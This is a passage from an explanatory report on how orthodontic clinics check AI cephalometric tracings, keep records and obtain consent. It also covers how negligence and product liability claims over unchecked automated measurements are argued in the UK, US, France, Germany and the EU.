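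The clinic can also use the same 30 images to test its corrections. A few weeks later, the clinician who will normally correct the program's tracings corrects them for these images, without seeing the hand tracings. If the corrected tracings differ from the hand tracings almost as much as before, either the clinician is leaving misplaced points alone or the program draws a line differently from the clinic.

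### Who may correct and who must sign

In the California Dental Association's *AI in dentistry* (2025), risk analysts at The Dentists Insurance Company recommend that everyone in the practice learn to interpret AI output and understand its limitations, and that dentists regularly verify it with traditional methods. They also recommend a protocol for human intervention when the AI flags something unusual. That trigger is too narrow for landmarks, because a program that misplaces gonion usually gives no warning. The clinic's protocol should require someone to look at the image whether or not the software flags a problem.

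Neither this advice nor Dental Protection's framework lists the tasks an assistant may do, and licensing rules vary by location. Where the rules allow it, a trained assistant can reasonably confirm the patient's identity, upload the image, check the ruler and point out a landmark that is obviously on the wrong structure.

Leaving all the corrections to an assistant is riskier. A tracing corrected by an inexperienced person may be little better than the automatic one, as with the dental student in Panesar and colleagues' test, yet it looks checked. The clinician responsible for the treatment plan should inspect the decisive landmarks and sign the report. Until then, the report should carry a label such as "automatic, not reviewed". Each person should work under their own login.

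A clinician can sign off on a measurement without noticing an error. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes one study in which physicians reviewing one another's radiotherapy plans missed 45% of simulated errors, and another in which checklists raised the rate of error detection by 20%. A short checklist beside the signature box is therefore a simple precaution, though nobody has tested one on cephalograms.

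Baroudi and colleagues also describe failure modes and effects analysis, in which staff go through each step of a process before starting it and ask what could go wrong, how likely and harmful it would be, and whether anyone would notice. A small clinic could do a simple version in a staff meeting. For example, uploading the wrong child's X-ray is unlikely but serious and hard to notice afterwards, so it deserves its own check.

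### Testing again after an update

The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) lists performance drift among the added risks of clinical AI and calls on health systems to track safety events linked to it. Drift can come from the software or from the clinic. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* distinguishes checks on individual cases from periodic monitoring and recommends watching for changes in protocols, technology and input images.

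The 30 trial images make a good test set for software changes. WebCeph's values were identical in Gürler and colleagues' repeat test, so any difference in the angles it gives for an old image probably means that the software or its settings have changed. Running five of the images every month would reveal most unannounced updates. The clinic has to upload them as new images, since the program might otherwise display the stored result. After any change, the clinic runs all 30 and compares the new values with the hand tracings.

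Nobody should correct the test images inside the program, because some makers train new versions on their users' corrections. A version trained on corrected test images would do better on those images than on new patients.

Old images can't reveal a change in the clinic's own X-rays. After buying a new X-ray machine, the clinic needs a fresh sample.

### A monthly re-trace and planted errors

Once a month, a colleague can re-trace N, A and B on unmarked copies of five randomly chosen cephalograms that a clinician has already signed. This takes about five minutes. One month's result is of little use on its own, because the average ANB difference between two orthodontists over five images is uncertain by about ±0.7°. Over 60 images in a year, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.2°, which is small enough to show whether one clinician's corrected values are consistently too high. An orthodontist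 who works alone could exchange images with another practice after removing the patients' names.

The exercise also preserves the skill of tracing by hand. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, suggest periodic manual work to limit automation bias, but didn't test it. Their department also requires new staff to learn to outline organs by hand before they use the software. The same rule would make sense for cephalometric tracing.

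Clinicians can practise looking for mistakes on tracings with planted errors. A colleague copies 20 old tracings, moves a landmark by about 3 mm in each, mixes them with unaltered ones and asks the clinician to find the errors. The copies must stay outside the patients' records so that nobody plans treatment from them. A clinician who finds 14 of the 20 errors has a detection rate of 70%, but with so few images the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%. Discussing the missed landmarks afterwards is more useful than the score.

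No trial has tested whether monthly re-tracing, planted errors or repeat testing after updates prevents wrong measurements in orthodontic patients.

### When a clinician stops changing anything

If a clinician never moves a landmark, either the software is very good or the clinician isn't checking its work. The clearest example of how to study this comes from Mason and colleagues' radiotherapy department in London. Software called MVision outlined healthy organs so that planners could limit the radiation reaching them, and about 40 staff reviewed the outlines. Every two months, a script compared the original outlines with the approved ones. The audit covered 1,255 patients over 18 months.

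The share of outlines that staff approved without changes rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of the rise came from changes to the software and to local practice. After the researchers excluded the organs affected by those changes, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Staff said they had adopted the software's more standard way of outlining and had stopped making edits that wouldn't affect treatment. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate change or automation bias, but thought it was probably both.

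The audit also found that, in one two-month period, the program outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in five of 11 patients. Staff had corrected the outlines or the error had made no clinical difference, but the pattern was visible only when someone looked at all the patients together.

Mason and colleagues couldn't easily separate the results by user. An orthodontic clinic with two or three clinicians can do this by hand if the program saves both the original and the corrected points. The clinic counts how often each clinician moved the decisive landmarks by more than 1 mm. Counting smaller movements too would tempt clinicians to nudge a few points for the sake of the audit.

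Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend tracking both the accuracy of AI output and the time radiologists spend adjusting it. If a clinician's corrections and review times both fall after the first few months, the clinic should compare the blind re-traces with the signed tracings. If they agree, the clinician has probably learned which points need attention. If they don't, the clinician is approving errors. With a product as inaccurate as WebCeph was in El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues' test, 20 tracings in a row without a correction would be a warning sign on their own.

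### What to write down

In its RECORDS list, Dental Protection advises clinicians to record the system's name and version, what they used it for, how its output compared with the clinical findings, the reasoning behind their decision, and what they told the patient. INFORMED adds that clinicians should explain why they accepted an output as well as why they overrode one. Explaining acceptance matters because, unless someone writes down the reason, there is no record that a clinician followed a wrong measurement. Perry and colleagues recommend much the same record.

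For a cephalogram, the clinic should also keep the original tracing, the corrected tracing and the names of the people who made and approved the changes. If the program can't store both tracings, staff can export the automatic one before correcting it. If the program doesn't display its version number, the next best record is the date of the analysis and the manufacturer's written answer about which version was in use.

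One item on the INFORMED list is to understand how the system reached its conclusion, which is more than most orthodontists can do. Nobody in a clinic can explain why a network put point A where it did, especially when the maker doesn't publish the design. But the orthodontist can show where the point is, how the angle follows from it and why the position looks right or wrong, which is more useful to record.

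Writing all this out for every patient would take too long. NHS England's *Examples of clinical records with or without standard operating protocols* shows how entries can be kept short by relying on a written practice protocol. The protocol describes the routine checks once, and the entry gives only what is particular to the patient. A stock sentence such as "AI tracing reviewed and agreed" gives no such detail. The DDU Journal's *AI and record keeping*, from a British dental defence organisation, warns that identical entries in many records raise doubts about all of them and could even lead to allegations of dishonesty.

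An entry for the 13-year-old girl might read as follows. (The program and the initials are invented.)

> Ceph traced with OrthoTrace 3.2 for jaw and incisor angles. Automatic tracing saved: ANB 4.9°, IMPA 99°.
>
> Moved A 1 mm back onto bone and lower incisor root end 2 mm forward: ANB 3.9°, IMPA 94°. Blind re-trace by KL: ANB 4.7°, average 4.3°.
>
> Borderline Class II. ANB not decisive; relied on set-back chin, Wits 3 mm and overjet 7 mm. Growth appliance offered now because of age.
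>
> Patient and mother told that software placed the points, that I corrected two, and that the jaw measurement is borderline. Both agreed to the appliance. MR

Anyone who later finds a mistake in the entry should add a dated correction and leave the original wording in place. *Record Keeping and Documentation*, a manual from the American insurer Dentist's Advantage, also advises that corrections preserve the integrity of the record, which may become evidence in a claim.

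### What to tell the patient

Clinicians can explain the software to patients without describing neural networks. In *Embracing AI*, Rattan (2026), who designed Dental Protection's framework, writes that clinicians should tell patients what the AI does in their care and what its benefits and limitations are. They should also tell patients that the clinician remains responsible for the decisions. Rattan also wants patients to know about false positives and false negatives. Those terms suit software that looks for tooth decay, but for a cephalogram it is clearer to say, "The computer marks points on your X-ray. It sometimes puts one in the wrong place, so I check the ones that matter for your treatment."

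Consent to send the image to the software maker's servers is separate from consent to treatment. In *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry*, Rattan (2026) gives Dental Protection's advice to obtain informed consent before using an AI tool that shares personal data with a third party. WebCeph, for example, runs on its maker's servers, so the clinic should ask the patient before uploading the X-ray, because the treatment-planning visit is too late.

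Professional bodies in several countries want consent to cover AI. In New Zealand, the Dental Council's *Use of AI in Oral healthcare* (2025) tells practitioners to explain what they will use AI for and get consent before using it. The California Dental Association advises using consent forms that mention AI explicitly. A form alone is a weak safeguard, since a parent can sign it without realising that software measured their child's jaw.

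Patients can also refuse AI-assisted care, and Medical Protection's *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* states that refusing shouldn't affect the care they receive. A clinic can only honour that if someone there can still trace a cephalogram by hand.

### Reporting a fault

A gonion landmark misplaced by 3 mm in one patient is an ordinary error that the clinician corrects. The clinic should report a repeated error, a measurement attached to the wrong patient, an unannounced change in results, or any error that harmed a patient or nearly did.

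Rattan advises clinicians to report significant discrepancies to the manufacturer through the product's feedback process. Perry and colleagues recommend also reporting unexpected differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Such reports can lead to improvements in the software. Mason and colleagues' department told its supplier that the program was cutting off the top of one heart outline, and a new version, which came about six months after the software was introduced, improved the outline. A useful report includes the software version, an anonymised image, the original and corrected landmarks, and what happened to the patient.

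A maker may not tell other clinics about a complaint, so clinicians should also report serious faults to the regulator. In Britain they can use the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and in the United States they can use the Food and Drug Administration's MedWatch. This is practical advice and does not cover what the law requires of makers and clinics after an incident.

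When the software makes an error, the clinic also has to find the patients affected. If an update misplaced point A for three months, staff can search the records for everyone whose image that version processed and recheck the tracings. They should start with patients waiting for extractions or surgery, because those plans can still change.

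## How a negligence claim over an unchecked measurement is argued

A patient who sues for negligence, for example because teeth were extracted before a measurement was rechecked, has to prove that the orthodontist had to take reasonable care (duty), failed to do so (breach), and thereby caused (causation) a harm that the law compensates (damage). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe much the same framework in the United States and Germany, with the burden of proof generally on the patient. In England and the United States, the patient has to show that each element is more likely true than not.

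### An extraction case from both sides

Suppose a 24-year-old woman has 4 mm of crowding in her lower jaw. The software marks the root end of a lower incisor 2 mm too far back and reports an IMPA of 100°. The correct value is 95°, the top of the normal range. Her orthodontist wants to bring the incisors back to 95° and allows 0.8 mm of space per degree, which adds 4 mm to the space needed. The apparent shortage is now 8 mm, so the orthodontist has two lower premolars extracted, and two upper ones to match.

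With the correct angle, the shortage would have been 4 mm, and many orthodontists would have made room by filing enamel or widening the arch slightly. The woman now thinks her lips look too flat. A second orthodontist enlarges the old X-ray and notices that the root end was marked in the wrong place.

The parties rarely dispute that the orthodontist owed the patient a duty of care. That duty arises when the orthodontist accepts the patient, and using software to place the landmarks doesn't remove it.

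To argue breach, her lawyer would point out that the clinic's automatic and final tracings are identical, that anyone could have enlarged the image, and that extraction is permanent. Such software is also known to be less reliable at locating incisor root ends, and *IA et responsabilité* lists landmark errors among the specific risks of AI in orthodontics.

The defence would reply that a wrong measurement doesn't prove negligence. Root ends are hard to see, and even the experienced examiner in Gürler and colleagues' study got different incisor angles with two methods. An orthodontist who looked at the root end and accepted the measurement may have made a reasonable mistake, but one who never opened the image has a much weaker defence for the same error.

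Hindsight helps the patient's case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality and can see it for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. An arrow marking the true root end on the radiograph would have the same effect. A fairer test is to have several orthodontists who know nothing about the claim trace an unmarked copy of the radiograph. If their IMPA values range from 93° to 97°, the software's 100° looks like an error they would have caught. If the values range from 91° to 101°, the defence can argue that a competent orthodontist might have got 100° by hand.

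### How courts decide what a competent orthodontist would do

American courts have traditionally judged negligence by professional custom. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that physicians must use the skill and knowledge other physicians normally have, and that jurors often choose between experts hired by the two sides. Courts in some states now apply a broader standard, based on what a reasonable physician would do. Dental cases also require an expert. In New York, patients need one even in Small Claims Court, according to *Commencing a Dental Malpractice Lawsuit*, a guide from the insurer MLMIC.

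If most orthodontists stopped checking landmarks, custom might protect those who didn't check, but it isn't a complete defence. Perry and colleagues cite *Helling v. Carey*, in which the Washington Supreme Court in 1974 held an ophthalmologist liable for not testing a patient for glaucoma. The profession didn't routinely test people of her age, but the court reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and cheap. The same is true of enlarging an X-ray to check the landmarks. If the check takes one minute and only one patient in 500 would otherwise lose teeth because of an error, preventing that loss takes about eight hours of work. Few courts have followed *Helling*, though, so a patient can't count on this argument.

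Perry and colleagues write that a dentist could also breach the standard of care by not using AI, for example by missing early decay when an authorised detection tool was available. A similar argument about cephalometric software would be weak today, because tracing by hand is still accepted and uncorrected software is often less accurate.

In England, the starting point is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of professionals in the same field would accept what they did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that a judge can reject those professionals' opinion if it doesn't withstand logical analysis.

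*Bolam* would protect the woman's orthodontist if the dispute were only about whether to extract at an IMPA of 100°, since responsible orthodontists disagree about such cases. It would help less if the orthodontist had not checked that measurement. An expert might testify that many colleagues also accept unchecked automatic tracings before extractions. The judge could then ask why it is logical to skip a one-minute check before a permanent treatment when published studies show errors at that landmark.

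French law measures care against the *données acquises de la science*, the accepted state of scientific knowledge, a phrase dating from a 1936 ruling of the Cour de cassation. *IA et responsabilité* applies this standard to AI, with the orthodontist still answerable for interpreting the output. French courts usually appoint an independent expert. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the same practice in Germany, where the expert's opinion often decides whether there was a breach. Published research on automated tracing would probably matter more to such an expert than how many local orthodontists skip the check. But the research gives no agreed tolerance for an incisor angle, so the expert would still have to use judgement.

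### Authorised software as a defence

Authorisation is at most a partial defence. It supports the argument that buying the product was reasonable, but not the argument that it was reasonable to accept this root end without checking it. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* describes liability as usually depending on whether the clinician's reliance on the tool violated established standards of care. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from the perspective of malpractice insurance, states that following an AI recommendation doesn't automatically meet the standard and that whoever signs off on the result is liable.

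The product's instructions can help the patient's case. If they require the clinician to review every landmark, an orthodontist who didn't was not using the software as the maker directed.

Reliance on the software is a better defence when the clinician couldn't have seen the fault. If the software showed the root end in the right place but calculated the angle from an older position, a careful look at the image wouldn't have revealed the error. The orthodontist might still have noticed that the four incisor and jaw angles didn't add up to 360°, but few orthodontists do that sum, so a court would be less likely to expect it.

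### Would a correct angle have saved the teeth?

Causation is often harder to prove than breach. If the breach was a failure to check, the woman has to show that a proper check would have revealed the error and that the correct angle would have changed the plan.

Checking might not have corrected the angle, and the correct angle might not have changed the treatment plan. In Panesar and colleagues' study, examiners left several incisor angles wrong even after correcting the software's points. The patient's orthodontist might also have looked at the point marking the root tip and left it where it was. The defence could cite the experiments in which cephalograms rarely changed orthodontists' treatment decisions. It could also argue that the patient's full lips or thin gums would have justified extractions even at 95°.

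Suppose there is a 70% chance that a check would have found the error, and a 70% chance that finding it would have changed the plan. The chance that a check would have saved the patient's teeth is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and she must show that it was above 50%. Courts rarely calculate like this, and a judge who considers the two questions separately could find both proven.

*Bolitho* addresses the defence that the breach made no difference. A doctor had failed to attend a child with breathing problems, and she argued that she wouldn't have put a tube in his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords accepted that the family could still win by proving that no responsible doctor would have withheld the tube, but they failed to prove it. Similarly, if the woman's orthodontist testifies, "I would have extracted at 95° anyway," the woman can try to show that no responsible orthodontist would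 have done so, though that would be difficult with 4 mm of crowding.

The result may also depend on the country. English courts don't normally compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). If the woman had a 40% chance of keeping her teeth, she would get nothing in England. A French court could award her a share of her damages for the lost chance, perhaps 40%. American states differ on whether to compensate for a lost chance.

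The clinic's records are the best evidence of the orthodontist's reasoning at the time. A note that reads "IMPA 100°, so extractions needed" nearly proves that the plan was based on the measurement. If a note written before the software's results appeared mentions full lips, thin gums and probable extractions, it is almost as strong evidence for the defence that the orthodontist had other reasons for the plan. Without a note, the orthodontist has to rely on memory years later, and the judge may suspect that the reasons were thought of only after the claim was made.

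If the automatic and final tracings are identical, nobody moved a point, but the orthodontist may still have looked at the tracing. A log showing that the orthodontist opened only the table of angles is stronger evidence that the tracing went unchecked. Running the old X-ray through the current software proves little if the maker has updated it since. Experts can, however, measure the angle again on the original X-ray, which isn't possible in a dispute about what a clinician felt or saw during an examination.

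The two sides could also test causation. Several orthodontists who don't know which side hired them could plan treatment from her full records, with half of them given an IMPA of 95° and the other half 100°. If both groups recommend extractions equally often, the error probably made little difference.

Damage is the most visible part of her claim because she has lost four sound teeth. She may also claim for the change in her face and the cost of further treatment. But the court has to compare her present condition with her likely condition without the extractions, when she might have had filed enamel and lower incisors that leaned further forward. Experts could also disagree about how much of the change in her lips the extractions caused.

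### Consent as a separate ground

The woman might have a claim even if the extractions were a reasonable choice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. If her orthodontist said the teeth had to come out and never mentioned filing enamel, she could argue that she had no real choice. She would have to convince the court that she would have refused the extractions, which would be easier if she had said beforehand that she wanted to keep her teeth.

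It is less clear whether the orthodontist also had to tell her that software had placed the points. A more persuasive complaint is that nobody told her the decision depended on an uncertain angle, because most patients would probably care more about that than about which program drew the line.

*IA et responsabilité* also treats informing the patient as part of the orthodontist's responsibility. In France, the practitioner must prove that they informed the patient. Some American states require practitioners to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, while others require them to disclose what practitioners usually do. In any of these countries, a signed form that lists general risks is weak evidence that anyone discussed treatment without extractions.

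### Blamed for following or for rejecting

Dental Protection's paper *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) warns that dentists could face a claim whether they accept or reject an AI output. A dentist who rejects an appropriate output may face an allegation of negligence if things go wrong. One who follows a wrong output risks becoming a "liability sink", the person who pays for a fault in a product they didn't design. Dental Protection wants the product's makers to share the liability, and illustrates the problem with two invented cases.

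In the first, Dr W's orthodontic patients send in photographs of their teeth, and an AI system checks the photographs. The system reports no concerns about Ms K, so Dr W sees her less often, and Ms K delays some of the remaining appointments because of work. Six months after her last visit to Dr W, her general dentist finds decay in several back teeth.

In the second case, Mr L has a sensitive upper tooth. His dentist, Dr P, sees nothing wrong, takes an X-ray and uses AI to help read it. The software reports decay between two premolars. Dr P drills into one of them and finds no decay. The tooth later fractures, and another dentist traces the pain to a failing filling in a nearby molar.

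Software contributed to the harm in both cases, but both dentists could have taken precautions. Dr W could have kept a minimum schedule of examinations, since photographs show little of what happens between back teeth. Dr P could have studied the X-ray without the software's marks and tested the neighbouring teeth before drilling. The paper doesn't say whether she did. Dental Protection defends dentists against claims, so it has an interest in spreading liability more widely, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

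The argument is strongest when clinicians can't check what the software used. The American Medical Association makes the same point about physicians, arguing that they shouldn't be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives one of the association's examples, a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician may be unable to verify.

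A landmark is much easier to check because the X-ray and the point are on the same screen, so it is reasonable to expect orthodontists to check the landmarks on which a permanent treatment depends. Blaming them for every millimetre of error would be unfair, because experts differ by that much and experiments show that experienced clinicians easily accept a wrong output.

An orthodontist who changes the software's measurement can also face a claim. Suppose the software had placed the woman's root end correctly and her orthodontist had moved it, lowering the IMPA from a correct 100° to 95°. The orthodontist might then have avoided extractions and pushed the incisors forward through thin bone. The woman could have sued over that decision too, with the software's original value as her best evidence. A second tracing by a colleague who hadn't seen either value would give the orthodontist some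 protection. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), says the safest approach for now is to use AI to confirm one's own judgement.

### What mock jurors decided

In 2020, Tobia and colleagues tested whether following AI advice makes a physician look more or less careful. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 after comprehension checks. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

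Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American and German adults and German physicians. The table gives the average ratings.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
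| Rejected unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

All four groups judged the physician more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that they replicated the earlier result, but among American adults the gap shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two surveys may have attracted different people.

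The data can't really show that German physicians, like the other groups, gave weight both to the AI's advice and to standard care, as the researchers also conclude. Whether the advice was standard made no significant difference to how the physicians judged a colleague's decision to accept or reject it, so they may have just preferred colleagues who followed the AI. With only 248 physicians across four versions, the study was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

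Extracting premolars is a standard treatment, so these results seem to favour the woman's orthodontist, who followed the software. But the software in the story recommended a dose, which participants couldn't check by looking at a picture. In the repeat experiment, the researchers also told participants that causation wasn't in dispute, whereas disputing causation is one of the main defences in the extraction case.

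A study in *NEJM AI* used cases closer to reading an X-ray. According to Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, researchers gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over an abnormality missed on a chest scan. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

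The woman's orthodontist is in a similar position to the radiologist who agreed with a wrong AI. The share of participants who found that radiologist liable was only six percentage points lower than for a radiologist without AI. With about 260 people in each of the five versions, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that making the same mistake as the software protects a clinician.

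When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient in that situation fell from half to a third. They may have concluded that if software also misses bleeds, the bleed must have been hard to see. In an orthodontic case, error rates could have the opposite effect, because a jury that hears how often software misplaces incisor root ends may ask why the orthodontist didn't check the software's placement.

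The same research group then tested whether an independent reading changes the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

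By contrast, an independent first look hardly improved the readings in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. It may therefore protect the clinician in court more than it protects the patient from the error.

None of these experiments tested the case of a clinician who accepted a wrong output without looking at the image. Their results also matter less outside the United States, because a judge decides almost all negligence cases in England, and French and German courts rely heavily on appointed experts. Most US claims settle before a verdict, but Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers still consider what a jury would probably decide when they negotiate.

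### Claims that have reached the courts

No court decision on an automated cephalometric measurement, or on dental AI more generally, has come to light. Patient complaints and compensation may have gone unnoticed, because settlements are often confidential and disciplinary decisions are scattered among many regulators. Experts quoted by Bettelheim in November 2026 saw few established precedents even in radiology, where AI is much more common.

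Too little time may have passed for claims to appear. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports Berlin's figures for one Illinois county, where the first lawsuit involving each technology came more than ten years after its introduction for ultrasound, eight years for CT and four years for MRI. Orthodontic claims could take even longer because many patients are children. In England, the usual three-year limit for bringing a claim starts at a child's 18th birthday, so someone treated at 13 could sue at 20.

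Until there are real cases, clinics should distrust any statistic about how much AI raises or lowers the risk of a dental claim, unless it comes with the number of claims, the period and the source.

The closest cases come from other branches of medicine. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason this way, a similar licence clause, which few orthodontists read, could leave the orthodontist as the only defendant.

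Two lawsuits in Texas concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reports that two patients who had strokes after an artery was injured claim the system's AI contributed. The claims are unproven, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* ("When medical AI reaches court") reports that the maker's owner denies there is any evidence linking the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected the maker's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of its documents, but did not find the maker at fault.

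Such documents could matter in an orthodontic case too. If the maker's tests had shown that its software often misplaced incisor root ends, the woman's lawyer would want to know whether the maker had warned the clinic. If it had, the orthodontist's failure to check would be harder to excuse; otherwise, the claim against the maker would be stronger. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* identifies the opacity of AI as an obstacle to establishing causation, so the claim against the maker may be harder to prove. To sue the orthodontist, she only has to show that a competent orthodontist would have noticed the misplaced point, not why the network misplaced it.

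## What software makers, practice owners and regulators answer for

The 24-year-old woman who lost four premolars may have a claim against the software's maker as well as her orthodontist. A product liability claim, unlike a negligence claim, doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. She has to prove only that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains.

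Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives two reasons for holding makers liable regardless of fault. Makers can spread the cost of injuries through insurance or prices, and injured people struggle to prove what went wrong. The second reason applies to a neural network whose maker doesn't publish its design.

Whether a patient can use this route depends on where she lives. The table covers the case in which her orthodontist used a tracing program in a web browser.

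| Place | Is the program a product? | Must she prove the maker careless? | Can a court presume causation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and Northern Ireland, new rules | Yes | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Great Britain now | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Great Britain, if proposed reforms pass | Yes | No | Not in the current proposals |
| United States | Courts differ | Depends on the state and the type of claim | Generally no |

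### The European Union

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly counts software as a product. Software includes cloud services, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), so the directive covers programs like WebCeph that run on the maker's servers. If the maker is outside the EU, as WebCeph's is, the patient can also claim against the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

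It is harder to say whether a root end marked 2 mm too far back makes the software defective. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts consider the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use. The maker could rely on its instruction to review every point, and the woman's lawyer could reply that unchecked use was foreseeable. Courts haven't been able to rule on these arguments, because the Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

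The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several situations:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for incisor root ends. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A landmark 23 mm from its true position might be an obvious malfunction, but one 2 mm away probably isn't.
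- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

The last rule should help patients more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where "more likely than not" is already enough. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. In the woman's case, an early note giving other reasons for the extractions would help the maker as well as the orthodontist.

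The orthodontist's failure to check doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. Suppose a court values the patient's loss at €40,000 and considers the maker and the orthodontist equally responsible. The patient can recover the full €40,000 from the maker, which may then be able to reclaim half from the orthodontist, depending on national law. The patient can also sue the orthodontist for negligence.

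A licence that makes the clinician responsible for all checking can't limit an injured patient's claim. Dental Protection describes the EU Directive as prohibiting any contract terms that cap or waive liability, but the Directive's text is narrower and protects only the injured person. The maker and the clinic may still be able to agree on who bears the final cost, so an orthodontist should look for an indemnity clause before accepting the licence.

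A practice that prints its own aligners could become a manufacturer too. Under the Directive, anyone who produces a product is its manufacturer, and digital files that control a production machine count as products. If the software segments a tooth wrongly and the practice prints an aligner that injures a patient, the patient might have a claim against both the practice and the software maker without proving that either was careless.

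EU countries must apply these rules from 9 December 2026. Germany published its new law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties to disclose evidence, which could presumably include a practice that holds the original tracing. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, a patient generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

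Products marketed earlier stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years. This could cause disputes over software that changes continuously. A maker might argue that its program has been on the market since 2020, while the patient argues that a newly trained network made it a different product. The version number and date in the clinic's records would then matter.

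### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) describes as focused on tangible items. The Act also covers components of a product. A patient might therefore be able to claim under the Act if the tracing program came built into the X-ray machine, but would probably have to prove negligence if the practice used the same program online.

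A patient in Belfast is in a better position because some EU product law, including the new Directive, still applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit Windsor Framework. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly could have asked the UK government to block the Directive. The Assembly's *Inquiry into Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), whose public survey received no responses, found that the new rules differed significantly from the old ones but would not have a significant, lasting negative effect on everyday life in Northern Ireland.

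The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, wants to update the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) call the Act "no longer fit for purpose". Its consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 (*Product liability*, project page), and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

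The Commission proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however the maker supplies them. It also suggests seven principles for judging whether a product is safe enough, listed in Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). Failing any one of them would be enough to make a product defective, and two are especially relevant to cephalometric software:

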